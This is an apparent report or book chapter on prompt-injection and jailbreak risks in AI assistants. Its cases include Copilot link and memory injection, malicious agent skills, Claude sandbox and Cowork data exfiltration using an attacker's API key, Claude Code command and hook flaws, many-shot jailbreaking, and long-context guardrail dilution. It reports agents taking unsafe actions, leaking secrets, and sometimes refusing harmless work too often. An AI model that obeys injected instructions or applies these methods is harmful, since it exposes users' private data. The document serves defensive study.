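Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a flaw in Copilot Personal, which is a separate product from Microsoft 365 Copilot, the one in the EchoLeak case. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) places the flaw in the enterprise product, but Varonis is more likely to be right because it found the flaw. Varonis had also found SearchLeak, a flaw in the enterprise product. According to The Next Web, SearchLeak could have exposed emails, calendar entries and files after a single click.

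In CoSnitch, the victim clicked a link to Microsoft's real Copilot site. The link contained the attacker's prompt, and an undocumented setting made Copilot run it as soon as the page loaded. Copilot then searched the victim's connected accounts, such as Gmail, and put what it found into a web address. The prompt told Copilot to summarize the page at that address, so it sent a request there. In one test, Varonis had Copilot retrieve an email containing a plain-text password.

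The attacker's words arrived as the user's own message, so this was not indirect injection in the strict sense. It still met the three-part condition, and it would have been of little use to an attacker before Copilot could read a user's mail and fetch pages. Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft patched it about eight months later, on August 18, 2026, compared with about four months for EchoLeak. Varonis saw no evidence that criminals had used the flaw.

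Another part of CoSnitch used indirect injection, and its effects lasted longer. Copilot Personal can save notes about a user and read them in later conversations, so the user doesn't have to repeat the same preferences every time. Varonis hid an instruction in a web page and asked Copilot to summarize the page. Copilot returned a normal-looking summary and also saved the attacker's text to its memory. The text then influenced every later conversation, even after a password change, until the user found it in the settings and deleted it.

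Memory weakens the defense of keeping untrusted pages and private data in separate sessions, which the three-part condition might suggest. An instruction can enter memory during a harmless session about a blog post and take effect weeks later, when the user asks about company accounts. The model then receives it as a note about the user, with nothing to show that a stranger wrote it.

A poisoned memory can do harm without sending any data out. In one of Varonis' examples, the saved text made Copilot tell the user that a known software flaw posed no risk. In a hypothetical example from Microsoft, a finance chief clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog post. Weeks later, the finance chief asks an assistant to compare cloud suppliers and commits millions based on its recommendation. Microsoft says it keeps adding protections to Copilot and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce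 reported behavior.

### Skill files

A skill is a package of instructions, code templates and other resources that teaches an agent how to do a particular job. For example, a skill might contain a company's tested procedure for preparing a monthly sales report. The agent reads the skill when the job comes up, so nobody has to retrain the model. *OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research reporting that good skills can make agents substantially better at practical tasks.

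Users can download skills that strangers publish on public marketplaces. Malicious skills are harder to defend against than malicious web pages. A developer can train a model to treat everything on a web page as information and ignore any commands in it, but the same rule would make skills useless, because an agent is supposed to follow them. David Schmotz and colleagues described this danger in a 2025 paper, *Agent skills enable a new class of realistic and trivially simple prompt injections*, and followed it in 2026 with a benchmark called *Skill-Inject*.

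Liu and colleagues say that existing tests of this kind used skills that researchers had poisoned by hand or generated, so they looked for dangerous skills that people had published. They collected 175,891 skills from two marketplaces. A scanner and two rounds of review by language models reduced these to 1,799 likely risks, about one in a hundred, and human experts checked the 263 used in the final test. Of these, 139 were plainly malicious and 124 were dangerous only in some circumstances. For instance, a backup skill that copies a folder to an outside server may do what one user wants but leak another user's data.

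Each skill came with a harmless task that the agent could finish without doing anything unsafe. The agents worked in a sandbox with invented passwords and imitation online services, and a language model judged each run from the agent's reply and the files and logs it left behind. The judge could therefore see what an agent had done as well as what it said. Liu and colleagues counted how often agents took the unsafe action and how often they warned the user. They tested 13 models in three agent programs, in 15 combinations. These eight used each company's own program:

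| Agent program | Model | Took the unsafe action | Warned the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 39.2% | 35.0% |
| Codex | GPT-5.3 Codex | 23.6% | 70.7% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 19.4% | 76.4% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.9% | 19.8% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3 Flash | 43.7% | 44.5% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.6% | 72.6% |
| Claude Code | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.5% | 47.9% |
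| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.1% | 78.3% |

The lowest rate in the test was 17.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6. These rates apply to agents that already have a risky skill installed, not to ordinary tasks. Every agent also had an extra instruction to put the user's goals above the skill's and to remember that the user might not know about hidden risks. Without that instruction, the rates might be higher.

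In all 15 combinations, most of the unsafe actions came from agents that showed no sign of noticing the risk. A smaller number of agents noticed it and went ahead anyway, or warned about it only after the damage was done. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this in 8.0% of cases.

On average, the agents took the unsafe action 22.0% of the time with plainly malicious skills and 35.6% of the time with skills whose safety depended on circumstances. They failed an average of 18.5% of the time when a skill sent data out, but about half the time when a skill expanded the agent's permissions or took over the context that governs its behavior. An agent that usually stops an obvious leak can therefore still accept changes that make a later leak possible.

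### Falling rates and what they can't guarantee

Ars Technica argues that language models cannot solve the root cause of prompt injection, so developers have to add guardrails instead. Its evidence includes an attack on Grok, xAI's chatbot, that still worked on August 20, 2026, although researchers had told xAI about it in June. Microsoft advises developers to assume that indirect injection is inevitable and to design systems that limit its effects.

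Liu and colleagues' results give some support to a more hopeful view. Google's rate fell by half between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in the same agent program and on the same tasks. OpenAI's fell from 39.2% to 19.4%, though the earlier model was a small one, so some of the improvement may be due to size. All of these models now have successors, which may do better.

The trend also bears on whether better models are easier to hijack. Ravia points out that if Copilot can carry out complicated requests for its user, it can carry them out for an attacker too. EchoLeak would have been less useful to an attacker if the model had been too weak to find the most sensitive item in a mailbox. But in the skill tests, the stronger models generally did less harm, apparently because they recognized more of the risks. Greater ability seems to have helped defense more than attack in those tests, at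 least against skills that nobody had designed to fool those particular models.

A real attacker can design for the target. Ravia's team worded its email specifically to get past Microsoft's classifier, and a fixed set of test skills can't measure that kind of effort. An attacker can also try many times. Suppose a future model follows only 1% of injected instructions. Someone who sends 100 different emails would then have the following chance of at least one success:

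1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

This assumes the attempts are independent. A hundred copies of the same email would help much less, because a model that ignores one copy will probably ignore the rest.

Both views can therefore be right. A model that reads instructions and data in one stream can still learn to tell them apart most of the time. People also receive both in one stream, and most of them ignore most fraudulent emails. But this is no guarantee, and a company whose assistant can read every employee's mail may need one. The guarantee has to come from software outside the model, such as a rule that blocks all outgoing requests once a session contains text from a stranger. That rule would have stopped EchoLeak even with the model completely fooled, but it would also stop the assistant from looking anything up online after reading a customer's email.

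Liu and colleagues measured a similar drawback when they tried to protect agents with a guard skill that explained what to look for. When agents could choose whether to read the guard, it helped only a little, since an agent that has not noticed a risk has little reason to consult it. When the researchers loaded the guard every time, unsafe actions fell from 20.5% to 7.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 43.7% to 22.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. They wrote the guard using the benchmark's own list of attack types, so it might do worse against unfamiliar ones. Loading it every time also made agents overcautious with harmless skills, in 22.5% of cases on a separate set of 40, compared with 1.9% when reading it was optional.

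## Code execution and the theft of user data

In October 2025, a researcher showed that Claude's sandbox could work as designed and still let a stranger take a user's earlier conversations. A sandbox should be a sturdier defense than a guard skill, which helps only if the agent follows it. The sandbox limits what an agent's programs can reach even after an outsider has fooled the agent.

### Why the sandbox got a network connection

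Code execution is useful for more than multiplying long numbers. If a user uploads a table of 10,000 sales and asks for the average, a short program can calculate it from every row. The model can also test a program it has written and use any error messages to fix mistakes before giving the program to the user.

Claude got a tool of this kind on September 9, 2025. Anthropic's *Claude can now create and edit files* (2025) promised cleaned data, statistical analysis and spreadsheets with working formulas, but gave no figures for accuracy gains. On launch day, the software developer Simon Willison gave the tool a spreadsheet and a picture of a chart and asked it to redraw the chart from the data. His *My review of Claude's new Code Interpreter* (2025) reports that the first attempt appeared to show the correct numbers, though he needed several more requests to get smooth lines.

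An older Claude tool ran small programs in the user's browser. The new one ran them in a sandbox on a server, where Claude could also install packages, which are ready-made software published by other programmers. A package might read an unusual file format or draw a map. Without a network connection, Claude would have only the packages Anthropic had installed in advance. OpenAI's equivalent tool had no internet access at the time and could not install more packages.

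Anthropic opened the connection only to a short list of approved sites. When Willison asked Claude to fetch ordinary web pages from the sandbox, the network blocked the requests, but installing a package worked. The default setting was called "Package managers only", but besides the main sources of packages, the list included GitHub, where programmers store and share code, and api.anthropic.com, the address through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude.

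### The October 2025 leak

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, saw a problem with that last address. Anyone can open a developer account with Anthropic, and all developer accounts use the same address. Each request includes a secret key that identifies the account. The service also stores files of up to 30 megabytes. A program in one user's sandbox could therefore upload a file to someone else's account if it had that account's key.

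Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes a test of this in which Rehberger played both the victim and the attacker. As the victim, he asked Claude to summarize a document that contained the attacker's hidden instructions. Claude followed them by looking up the victim's most recent conversation, saving it as a file in the sandbox, and running a program that uploaded the file with the attacker's key. The conversation then appeared in the attacker's account. The network filter allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was on the approved list.

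The attack worked on the first try, but Claude then refused the instructions for some time until Rehberger found a version it accepted. He gave no success rate. His test is good evidence that the leak was possible, but it provides little evidence of how often a real attacker would have succeeded.

### A risk that needed several upgrades

Rehberger's attack met the same three-part condition as the Copilot leaks. The document contained the outsider's text, and three upgrades gave Claude access to the private data and a way to send it out. The table shows what hidden instructions in a document could have achieved with each combination of upgrades. It leaves out other ways to get data out of Claude, such as links and connected services.

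| What Claude had | What an attacker could get |
|---|---|
| Code execution only | A program of the attacker's choice, running in a sandbox it cannot send data from |
| Chat memory only | Old conversations in Claude's input, with no way to send them out |
| Code execution and network access | Files and other data from the current conversation |
| Code execution, network access and chat memory | Earlier conversations as well |

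The table has no separate row for network access because the sandbox's connection is useless without code to run. Code execution and network access were already enough to leak data, and chat memory made the potential leak worse by adding everything the user had discussed in earlier chats. Before Claude could search those chats, a user who uploaded a stranger's document to a new chat containing nothing private would have had little private data to lose.

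The upgrades came out within about three months of each other. Claude became able to search past chats in August 2025, according to BGR's *Claude Memory Is Now Available To Pro And Max Subscribers*, and the code tool followed in September. On October 23, two days before Rehberger sent in his report, Axios' *Anthropic's Claude adds new memory features* (2025) reported that Anthropic was extending its fuller memory feature to individual subscribers.

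A developer who tests upgrades one at a time can easily miss this risk. A test of chat memory would check whether Claude recalls the right things, and a test of the sandbox would check whether programs can break out of it. Claude could have passed both. Testing every combination quickly becomes a lot of work, since ten features make 45 pairs and 120 sets of three. A developer can reduce the work by listing which features hold private data, which bring in outside text and which can send something out, and then testing only the paths that connect all three kinds.

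The combination has also become more common. At launch, the code tool was experimental and users had to turn it on. Anthropic's documentation for the tool, *Create and edit files with Claude*, now lists code execution and network access as on by default for individual plans. Anthropic also turns memory on by default for these plans.

### Anthropic's response

Anthropic knew about the general danger from the start. It warned in its launch announcement that the feature "may put your data at risk", and explained in the documentation that indirect prompt injection could make Claude read sensitive data and send it out over the network. Anthropic advised users to watch Claude at work and stop it if it did anything unexpected. Willison called this "unfairly outsourcing the problem to Anthropic's users", although he admitted he wasn't sure what more the company could do.

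Rehberger suggested letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account. He reported the leak on October 25, 2025. Anthropic closed the report an hour later, saying the leak was a model safety issue and therefore out of scope for its security program. Rehberger disagreed, writing that "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." On October 30, Anthropic told him that leaks of this kind were in scope and that it had closed the report because of a process error. By then he had published his findings, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration*.

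The classification affects which fix a company looks for. If the fault lies in the model, the obvious remedy is to train Claude to ignore hidden instructions more often. If it lies in the network settings, engineers can block the upload regardless of what Claude does. Rehberger was right to blame the settings, because a filter that checked the key would have stopped his attack.

The issue remained after it was put in scope. In January 2026, Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that can use a folder on the user's computer. Two days later, the security company PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which shows the same weakness. In its demonstration, a user gave Cowork a folder of confidential property files and a document containing instructions in tiny white letters. Cowork then uploaded a loan estimate containing parts of people's social security numbers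 to the attacker's Anthropic account without asking the user for approval.

That attack used the same address, file service and trick with the key. It did not need chat memory, because the folder already held the private data. PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a small model, for the main demonstration, but also extracted customer records through Claude Opus 4.5, which was better at resisting injected instructions. PromptArmor wrote that Anthropic had acknowledged Rehberger's finding without fixing it. Apostol (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* that Anthropic planned to update Cowork.

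Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes the eventual fix. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one. Anthropic added a program inside the virtual machine that intercepts requests to api.anthropic.com and passes on only those that carry the session's own token, so a request with an attacker's key fails. Rehberger had proposed a very similar fix seven months earlier. Anthropic also concluded more generally that approving a site means approving every function anyone can reach through it. When the company approved api.anthropic.com so that Cowork could communicate with Claude, it had also allowed Cowork to upload files to any account.

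It is unclear whether the original chat tool got the same fix, because Anthropic describes the fix only for Cowork and there is no public confirmation that the chat tool's leak is closed. In November 2026, Anthropic's documentation for the chat tool still listed api.anthropic.com as an approved site and included a warning that Claude could leak data. This does not prove that the leak still works, since Cowork's fix also leaves the address open and checks the token instead.

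### Flaws in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, runs on the developer's machine, where it can read files and run commands. At first, its main safeguard was to ask permission before running a command. Approving every harmless command would be tedious, so Anthropic let some run automatically.

In May 2025, Rehberger found that the commands Claude Code runs automatically, without asking the developer, included several that check whether a website is reachable. Looking up a site's name sends that name across the internet, and the name can contain stolen data. Text hidden in a file could therefore make Claude Code read a developer's secret keys and send them out without permission. According to Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*, Rehberger found the risky commands by giving Claude Code the list of automatic commands and asking it to look for a way around the rules. OSV's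 *GHSA-x5gv-jw7f-j6xj* (2025), the public advisory for CVE-2025-55284, attributes the flaw to an overly broad list of safe commands and rates its severity at 7.1 out of 10.

This flaw and the chat tool's leak have the same cause. In both, Anthropic approved something for its ordinary purpose, and an attacker used it to carry data out. But Anthropic handled the two reports very differently. It fixed the Claude Code flaw within 11 days.

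*Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three more flaws that the security company Check Point found in Claude Code. An attacker could exploit all three through a settings file, without having to fool the model. The file is stored in a software project so that everyone on the team gets the same configuration. Anyone who can add files to the project can change the settings, and developers often download projects from strangers.

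One of these settings, the "hook", improves reliability. It runs a chosen command at a fixed moment, for example to tidy the code after every edit. The command always runs, whereas a model might fail to do it. Donenfeld and Vanunu wrote a hook that opened the calculator when Claude Code started. As soon as they confirmed that they trusted the folder, the calculator opened with no further prompt. An attacker could have put any command in the hook.

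| Flaw | What went wrong | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-55284 | Approved commands could send out data | May 26, 2025 | June 6, 2025 |
| Hooks | A project's commands ran without their own approval | July 21, 2025 | August 26, 2025 |
| CVE-2025-59536 | A project's commands ran before the user answered the trust question | September 3, 2025 | September 22, 2025 |
| CVE-2026-21852 | The developer's Anthropic key went to an attacker's server before the user answered | October 28, 2025 | December 28, 2025 |

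The Cloud Security Alliance gives CVE-2025-59536 a severity of 8.7, higher than that of the flaw Rehberger found. An attacker could use it to run any command without having to get past Claude's judgment. Better training against injected instructions would not have helped with Check Point's three flaws. Anthropic fixed the last two by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer, and the hook flaw mainly with a clearer warning.

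The key stolen through the last flaw led to another risk from combined features. People could not download files that a colleague had uploaded to a team's shared storage, but they could download files that Claude's code tool had created there. Donenfeld and Vanunu asked Claude to copy an uploaded file, then downloaded the copy.

### Defenses and what they cost

Asking the user for permission has proved a weak defense. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved about 93% of requests and paid less attention the more requests they saw. Anthropic then added a sandbox that blocks network access by default and lets Claude Code work freely inside the project folder. The sandbox cut permission requests by 84%, making Claude Code more convenient as well as safer.

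Defenses inside the model have gaps too. Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 resists all but about 0.1% of single injection attempts in one benchmark, but attacks succeeded in 5% to 6% of cases when attackers had 100 tries and could adapt. Screening the text that goes into the model can also fail, because code execution can turn content that filters cannot read into content the model trusts. SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (August 2026) covers research in which Adversa AI found this problem in both models.

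In February 2026, Anthropic's own testers emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Along with routine setup steps, the prompt included an instruction to send the employee's cloud passwords to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Because the employee had entered the prompt, Claude had little basis for treating it as malicious. Anthropic concluded that only limits on network access and on which files Claude could read would have stopped the attack.

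The simplest such limit is to switch the network off. Anthropic's documentation says this entirely eliminates the risk of leaks from the sandbox, but that connected outside services can still communicate. The user can then no longer install new packages or fetch live data. Team customers may also find it hard to know which setting applies to them, because the documentation describes their network access as off by default in one place and on in another.

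Willison (2026), in *What we learned today about this ChatGPT "container" environment*, found that ChatGPT's sandbox blocked general internet access from code but could install packages through an internal OpenAI service. That removes the need for a list of outside sites, but a program still can't collect live data from the web. Users evidently want more, since by August 2026 OpenAI also offered ChatGPT Work, which runs code with real internet access (news.baeke.info, 2026).

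Tying network access to the user's own account, as Cowork now does, inconveniences users much less. Most people will never notice it, although it would presumably block a developer who wanted to test a program with a second Anthropic account. However, someone has to build a check for each site. GitHub is also on the chat tool's approved list, and strangers can have accounts there too. Willison suspected at launch that GitHub offered many ways to leak data, and Rehberger thought other approved sites might allow attacks like his, but neither demonstrated one.

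Claude Code's web version has a check of this kind for GitHub. According to InfoQ (2025), the sandbox holds only a limited credential, and a separate service lets Claude send changes only to the branch (a separate line of work within the project) chosen for the task. This follows the principle of least privilege, which is to give a program only the access its job requires. These limits also mean that the agent can't fix a related fault in another project and that a person has to merge its changes.

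Cowork applies the same principle to files. Users choose which folder it can access, and can let it read files without changing them, or change them without deleting any. A read-only agent is safer but can't tidy up a folder. The virtual machine also caused problems. When it failed to start, Cowork stopped working entirely, so Anthropic moved the part that interacts with the user outside the virtual machine. Companies also complained that their security software could not monitor activity inside it.

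Isolation only helps if the boundary holds and the approved sites are safe. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* says Claude Code's sandbox keeps even a successful injection "fully isolated", which is too strong for any sandbox with an approved site that accepts uploads from strangers. The boundary can also fail. TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* reports that in July 2026, researchers escaped Cowork's virtual machine on a Mac through a flaw in Linux. Later versions run in the cloud by default.

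A more ambitious defense is to track where text came from. Software would label each passage as coming from the user, a company file or a stranger, and block risky actions that a stranger's text could have influenced. Cowork's token check does only a small part of this. It identifies the account a request belongs to, but not whether the user or a hidden instruction prompted the request.

Labels are also easy to lose. If one agent reads a web page and passes a summary to another, the second agent may treat the summary as the work of a trusted agent. Anthropic warns that this could give injected instructions more authority than they had on the page. If the software instead keeps the label on everything the text might have influenced, it will block a lot of legitimate work.

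Claude already has a similar but blunt rule for tracking private data. After it uses a person's linked financial accounts in a chat, it may be unable to run code in that chat. Anthropic gives no reason for the rule in its documentation, but the rule keeps bank data away from a tool that could send it out. The user can still get a table or a plain text file, but may have to build an Excel budget by hand.

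## Longer context windows

Claude's rule about bank data guards against the risk of combining two features in the same chat, but a longer context window can help an attacker by itself, without a tool, a network connection or a stranger's document. The growth of context windows from about 4,000 tokens to 1 million made room for a jailbreak that uses many examples to override refusal training.

### Hundreds of examples in one prompt

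In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker writes a fake conversation in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another. The attacker's real question comes at the end, and the model tends to answer it as the fake assistant would. Each question and answer pair is one "shot". Anthropic ran most of its tests on Claude 2.0, a model from 2023, and found that the attack didn't work at all with 5 shots but worked consistently with 256.

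The model and the kinds of request stayed the same, so the extra examples must have caused the change. Harmful answers were still becoming more common when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. If those prompts held 256 examples, each example took up about 270 tokens. At that length, a 4,000-token window would have had room for about 15, so short windows had unintentionally protected models by limiting the number of examples.

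The examples don't have to be about the subject of the real question, as long as they are varied enough. When Anthropic tested requests for help with deception, examples that were all about discrimination failed, but examples from every harmful category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception. Someone who doesn't know enough about a dangerous subject to write examples of it might therefore still be able to use the attack.

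The attack also worked on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. About 128 examples were enough to make every model give the harmful answers in a test of malevolent personality traits. A separate group within Anthropic then used its own code to try the attack on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. The attack succeeded more often against Claude 2.0 than any other jailbreak in the comparison, sometimes by a wide margin. The basic attack required developer access because the ordinary ChatGPT and Claude websites didn't let users insert an invented conversation history.

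### The power law

Anthropic found that the attack grows stronger along a predictable curve:

−E[log *P*(harmful answer | *n* examples)] = *C* × *n*⁻ᵅ + *K*

Here *n* is the number of examples in the prompt, *P* is the probability that the model then gives the harmful answer, and E is the average over many requests. The logarithm of a probability is zero when an event is certain and becomes more negative as the event becomes less likely. Because of the minus sign, the left side is zero when the model is certain to give the harmful answer and increases as that answer becomes less likely.

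On the right side, *C* sets the height of the curve, and α sets how fast it falls as the attacker adds examples. *K* is a floor that the curve approaches but never crosses, however long the prompt. If *K* is zero, the curve becomes a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, where *C* sets the line's intercept and α sets its steepness.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *C* is 8, α is 0.5 and *K* is 0. For a single request with 16 examples, the right side is 8 ÷ 4 = 2, so the probability is e⁻², or about 14%. With 256 examples, the right side is 8 ÷ 16 = 0.5, and the probability is about 61%. Each fourfold increase in examples halves the right side, whether the increase is from 1 to 4 or from 100 to 400.

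Anthropic measured the probability of particular harmful answers, but a model could also give a harmful answer worded differently. The curve is therefore better for predicting how an attack will strengthen than for estimating its success rate. It also shows an attack getting stronger while successes are still too rare to count.

Ordinary learning from examples follows the same kind of curve. If a prompt contains pairs of English and French words, a model will usually translate the next English word, and more pairs tend to help. This is called in-context learning because the model picks up the task from its input without retraining. Anthropic measured it on six harmless test sets, including ones on logic, trivia and common sense, and found power laws there too. Many-shot jailbreaking appears to be the same process, but with examples that teach harmful behavior. Each example is evidence of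 how the assistant in this conversation behaves, and each adds less evidence than the one before.

The matching curves suggest, but don't prove, that the same mechanism produces both. Anthropic also analyzed a simplified mathematical model of induction heads, the parts of a language model that find an earlier pattern and copy what followed it. Two versions of the induction-head mechanism produced power laws, but Anthropic left it to others to test whether real models work this way.

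If a model learns harmful and useful behavior from examples through the same mechanism, a developer who stops it from learning harmful behavior this way may also stop it from learning useful behavior. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family also tended to learn faster from examples, so an attacker needed fewer examples. Making a model larger and lengthening its context window may each help the attacker.

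### Why extra training only delayed the attack

Anthropic tracked the curve while it trained models to be helpful, honest and harmless. This training raised *C*, so the models became less likely to answer a harmful question that came with no examples, but it did not lower α. Anthropic then trained models specifically on many-shot attacks with up to ten examples, rewarding or demonstrating harmless replies. The result was much the same, and harmful answers still became more likely with every added example.

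In the invented case above, suppose training doubles *C* from 8 to 16. The probability with 256 examples falls from 61% to 37%, but an attacker who uses 1,024 examples raises it back to 61%. This is why Anthropic wrote that fine-tuning "merely delayed the jailbreak".

Delaying a many-shot attack works as a defense if the attacker fills the context window before the attack succeeds. Anthropic accepts that this might be enough for a product with a limited window. But each time the developer extends the window, the safety margin shrinks, and an attacker can shrink it further by adding another jailbreak. When Anthropic combined many-shot prompts with one older technique, harmful answers became more likely at every length it tested.

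Limiting the context window would stop the attack, but users would lose the benefits of longer inputs. Changing the prompt before it reached the model looked more promising. In one test, a prompt with 205 examples got a harmful answer 61% of the time. When Anthropic added warnings about jailbreaks before and after the prompt, the rate fell to 2%.

According to the research paper, the 2% rate came from warnings added to the prompt, although Anthropic's announcement describes its methods of this kind as "classification and modification of the prompt", which might suggest a filter that blocks attacks. Adding a set of refusals before the prompt lowered the rate only to 54%. The warnings may have worked better because one of them came after all 205 examples, just before the model began its answer, and was explicit about what was going on. Anthropic did not test that explanation or determine how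 much the warnings would interfere with harmless requests.

### Flattening the curve

A year later, in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) managed to flatten the curve itself by combining a change to the input with extra training. Nina Panickssery had also worked on Anthropic's study.

A chat model's input contains special markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's. A company that runs a model on its own servers can delete these markers from anything a user types. The attacker then has to invent substitutes, which makes the fake conversation look less like a real one. Ackerman and Panickssery used about 4,000 conversations for the training. Some were many-shot attacks that ended with the assistant breaking the pattern and replying properly. Others were normal chats and number puzzles, included to preserve the model's ordinary abilities.

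Researchers tested the small model Llama-3.1-8B on three sets of harmful questions and one set of prompts designed to produce insults. With 48 examples, or 28 in one set, the original model was highly vulnerable. Training alone almost eliminated the jailbreaks. With both defenses, adding examples no longer made harmful answers more likely in three of the four sets.

In the remaining set, the trend still pointed toward failure as the number of examples grew. Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that the trained model would start to fail at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They could not test this because their version of the model had a context window of only 8,192 tokens. A 1-million-token window holds about 30 times as many tokens as the predicted failure would take, so the experiment doesn't show whether the defense would hold in today's models.

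It is also unclear why their training changed the slope when Anthropic's did not. They used different models and trained on longer attacks, with 8 to 65 examples, which may have taught the model to resist the pattern itself and not just short versions of it.

The two studies also seem to disagree about the markers. Anthropic found that using different markers didn't change the slope and, if anything, made the attack more effective. Ackerman and Panickssery found that deleting the real markers was enough to stop the jailbreaks in three of their four sets. But Anthropic tested this only on insults, where the slope didn't change in the later study either.

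At least in this small model, the defenses blocked the harmful lesson with little measurable loss of usefulness. The trained model refused fewer harmless requests than before and at least as many harmful ones, and it could still learn a new task from examples.

### Long inputs without hostile examples

Most long prompts contain contracts, code or old messages, with no examples of misbehavior. *RAG-Safety-Bench* found that random harmless documents did not weaken refusals, but its tests used far less text than a modern context window can hold. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested inputs of up to 200,000 tokens. It gave agents harmless simulated tools and harmful multi-step tasks, such as producing and posting disinformation. The input was padded with random tokens, fiction, encyclopedia articles or other tasks.

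These are the results with random tokens after the task:

| Model | Stated window | Refusals of harmful tasks as padding grew | Performance on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million tokens | Rose from about 5% to about 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million tokens | Fell from about 80% | Fell to zero |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 tokens | Stayed very high | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest test |
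| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 tokens | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the limit | Fell by 10 points |

It is unclear how far Grok's refusal rate fell. The paper's abstract gives a rate of about 10% with 200,000 tokens of padding, but its results section describes the rate as "half as high" as before, which would mean about 40%. GPT-5 could not handle 200,000 tokens, so its padding stopped at 150,000.

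Whichever figure is right, Grok did not complete more harmful tasks. Its performance on both harmful and harmless tasks dropped sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. A model that can no longer follow its task may fail both to recognize it as harmful and to carry it out. Reporting only the refusal rate would make Grok look much more dangerous in long contexts than it was.

The same caution applies to treating GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals as an improvement. Its performance on harmless tasks halved over the same range, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. At 800,000 tokens the model refused less than at 200,000, but its performance was even worse.

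DeepSeek-V3.1 is the more worrying case, though the effect was small. Its scores on harmful tasks rose somewhat as padding grew from zero to 50,000 tokens, possibly because the padding made it refuse slightly less often before it began to impair its ability to do the tasks.

Some agents used a tool at least once before they refused. By that point, an agent in real use might already have looked up a victim or contacted an outside service. These late refusals were a small share of the total, but the share grew with longer inputs, especially for Grok.

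Random tokens are an extreme test. GPT-4.1-nano performed better when the padding was fiction or encyclopedia articles, and worst when it was other tasks that the model was supposed to ignore. Both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok lost performance more slowly when the padding came before the task. Pasting a long document after a request may therefore give worse results than putting the request last.

### Long documents about a harmful subject

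*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested models in situations closer to everyday use. It paired real web documents on sensitive subjects with related requests that could lead to harm, such as a request to exaggerate a patient's symptoms. The 1,543 documents or sets of documents averaged 5,424 words. Of the 16 models tested, only two versions of Claude 3.5 gave safe answers in more than 55% of cases.

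Every model did better when it received the request without the document, but the scoring exaggerates the difference. Lu and colleagues put each request once before the document and once after it, and counted the case as safe only if both answers were safe. Without a document, one safe answer was enough. The last column below shows the score that a model would get on two independent attempts without a document, if both had to be safe:

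| Model | Safe without a document | Safe with a document, both times | Two independent tries without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 77.7% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.9% | 51.6% | 59.1% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 40.4% | 54.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2% | 13.4% | 55.1% |

Two answers to the same request are rarely independent, since a model that answers safely once will probably do so again. The stricter rule therefore probably has a smaller effect than the last column implies. It could still explain much of the drop for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but not the drop for Llama-3.1-8B, which fell about 42 points below even that column's estimate.

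Lu and colleagues then tested whether length or subject matter was responsible. With the length held constant, all four models in this test were least safe when the document was relevant to the request. In another test, they started with the most relevant paragraphs and gradually added the rest. GPT-4o became much less safe within the first 500 words and then hardly changed, even beyond 8,000. That fits the earlier evidence that relevant documents make models refuse less often, and suggests that length itself had little effect on GPT-4o. Two Llama models kept getting less safe as the text grew, so length probably mattered for them too.

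Safety also varied by task. On average, the 16 models were safe 46.3% of the time when they answered questions about a document, but only 25.3% when they summarized and 23.6% when they rewrote. Summarizing and rewriting are among the main reasons to give a model a long document.

### How dilution weakens guardrails

A company can still block a harmful answer with a guardrail classifier, as Llama Guard 3 did with most of the answers that followed a web fetch. But developers have trained and tested these classifiers almost entirely on short texts. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 of them, counting the strict and loose settings of two classifiers separately. The researchers placed harmful passages in harmless Wikipedia text and measured recall, the share of harmful cases that a classifier flags. Recall fell by an average of 50 points as the total length grew from about 250 to 32,000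 words.

| Classifier | Recall at about 250 words | Recall at about 32,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict | 87.9% | 33.5% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 68.9% |

The classifiers' accuracy on harmless text fell by only 1.3 points on average. Most of them had become more likely to label any text safe, rather than simply making more errors of both kinds on long inputs.

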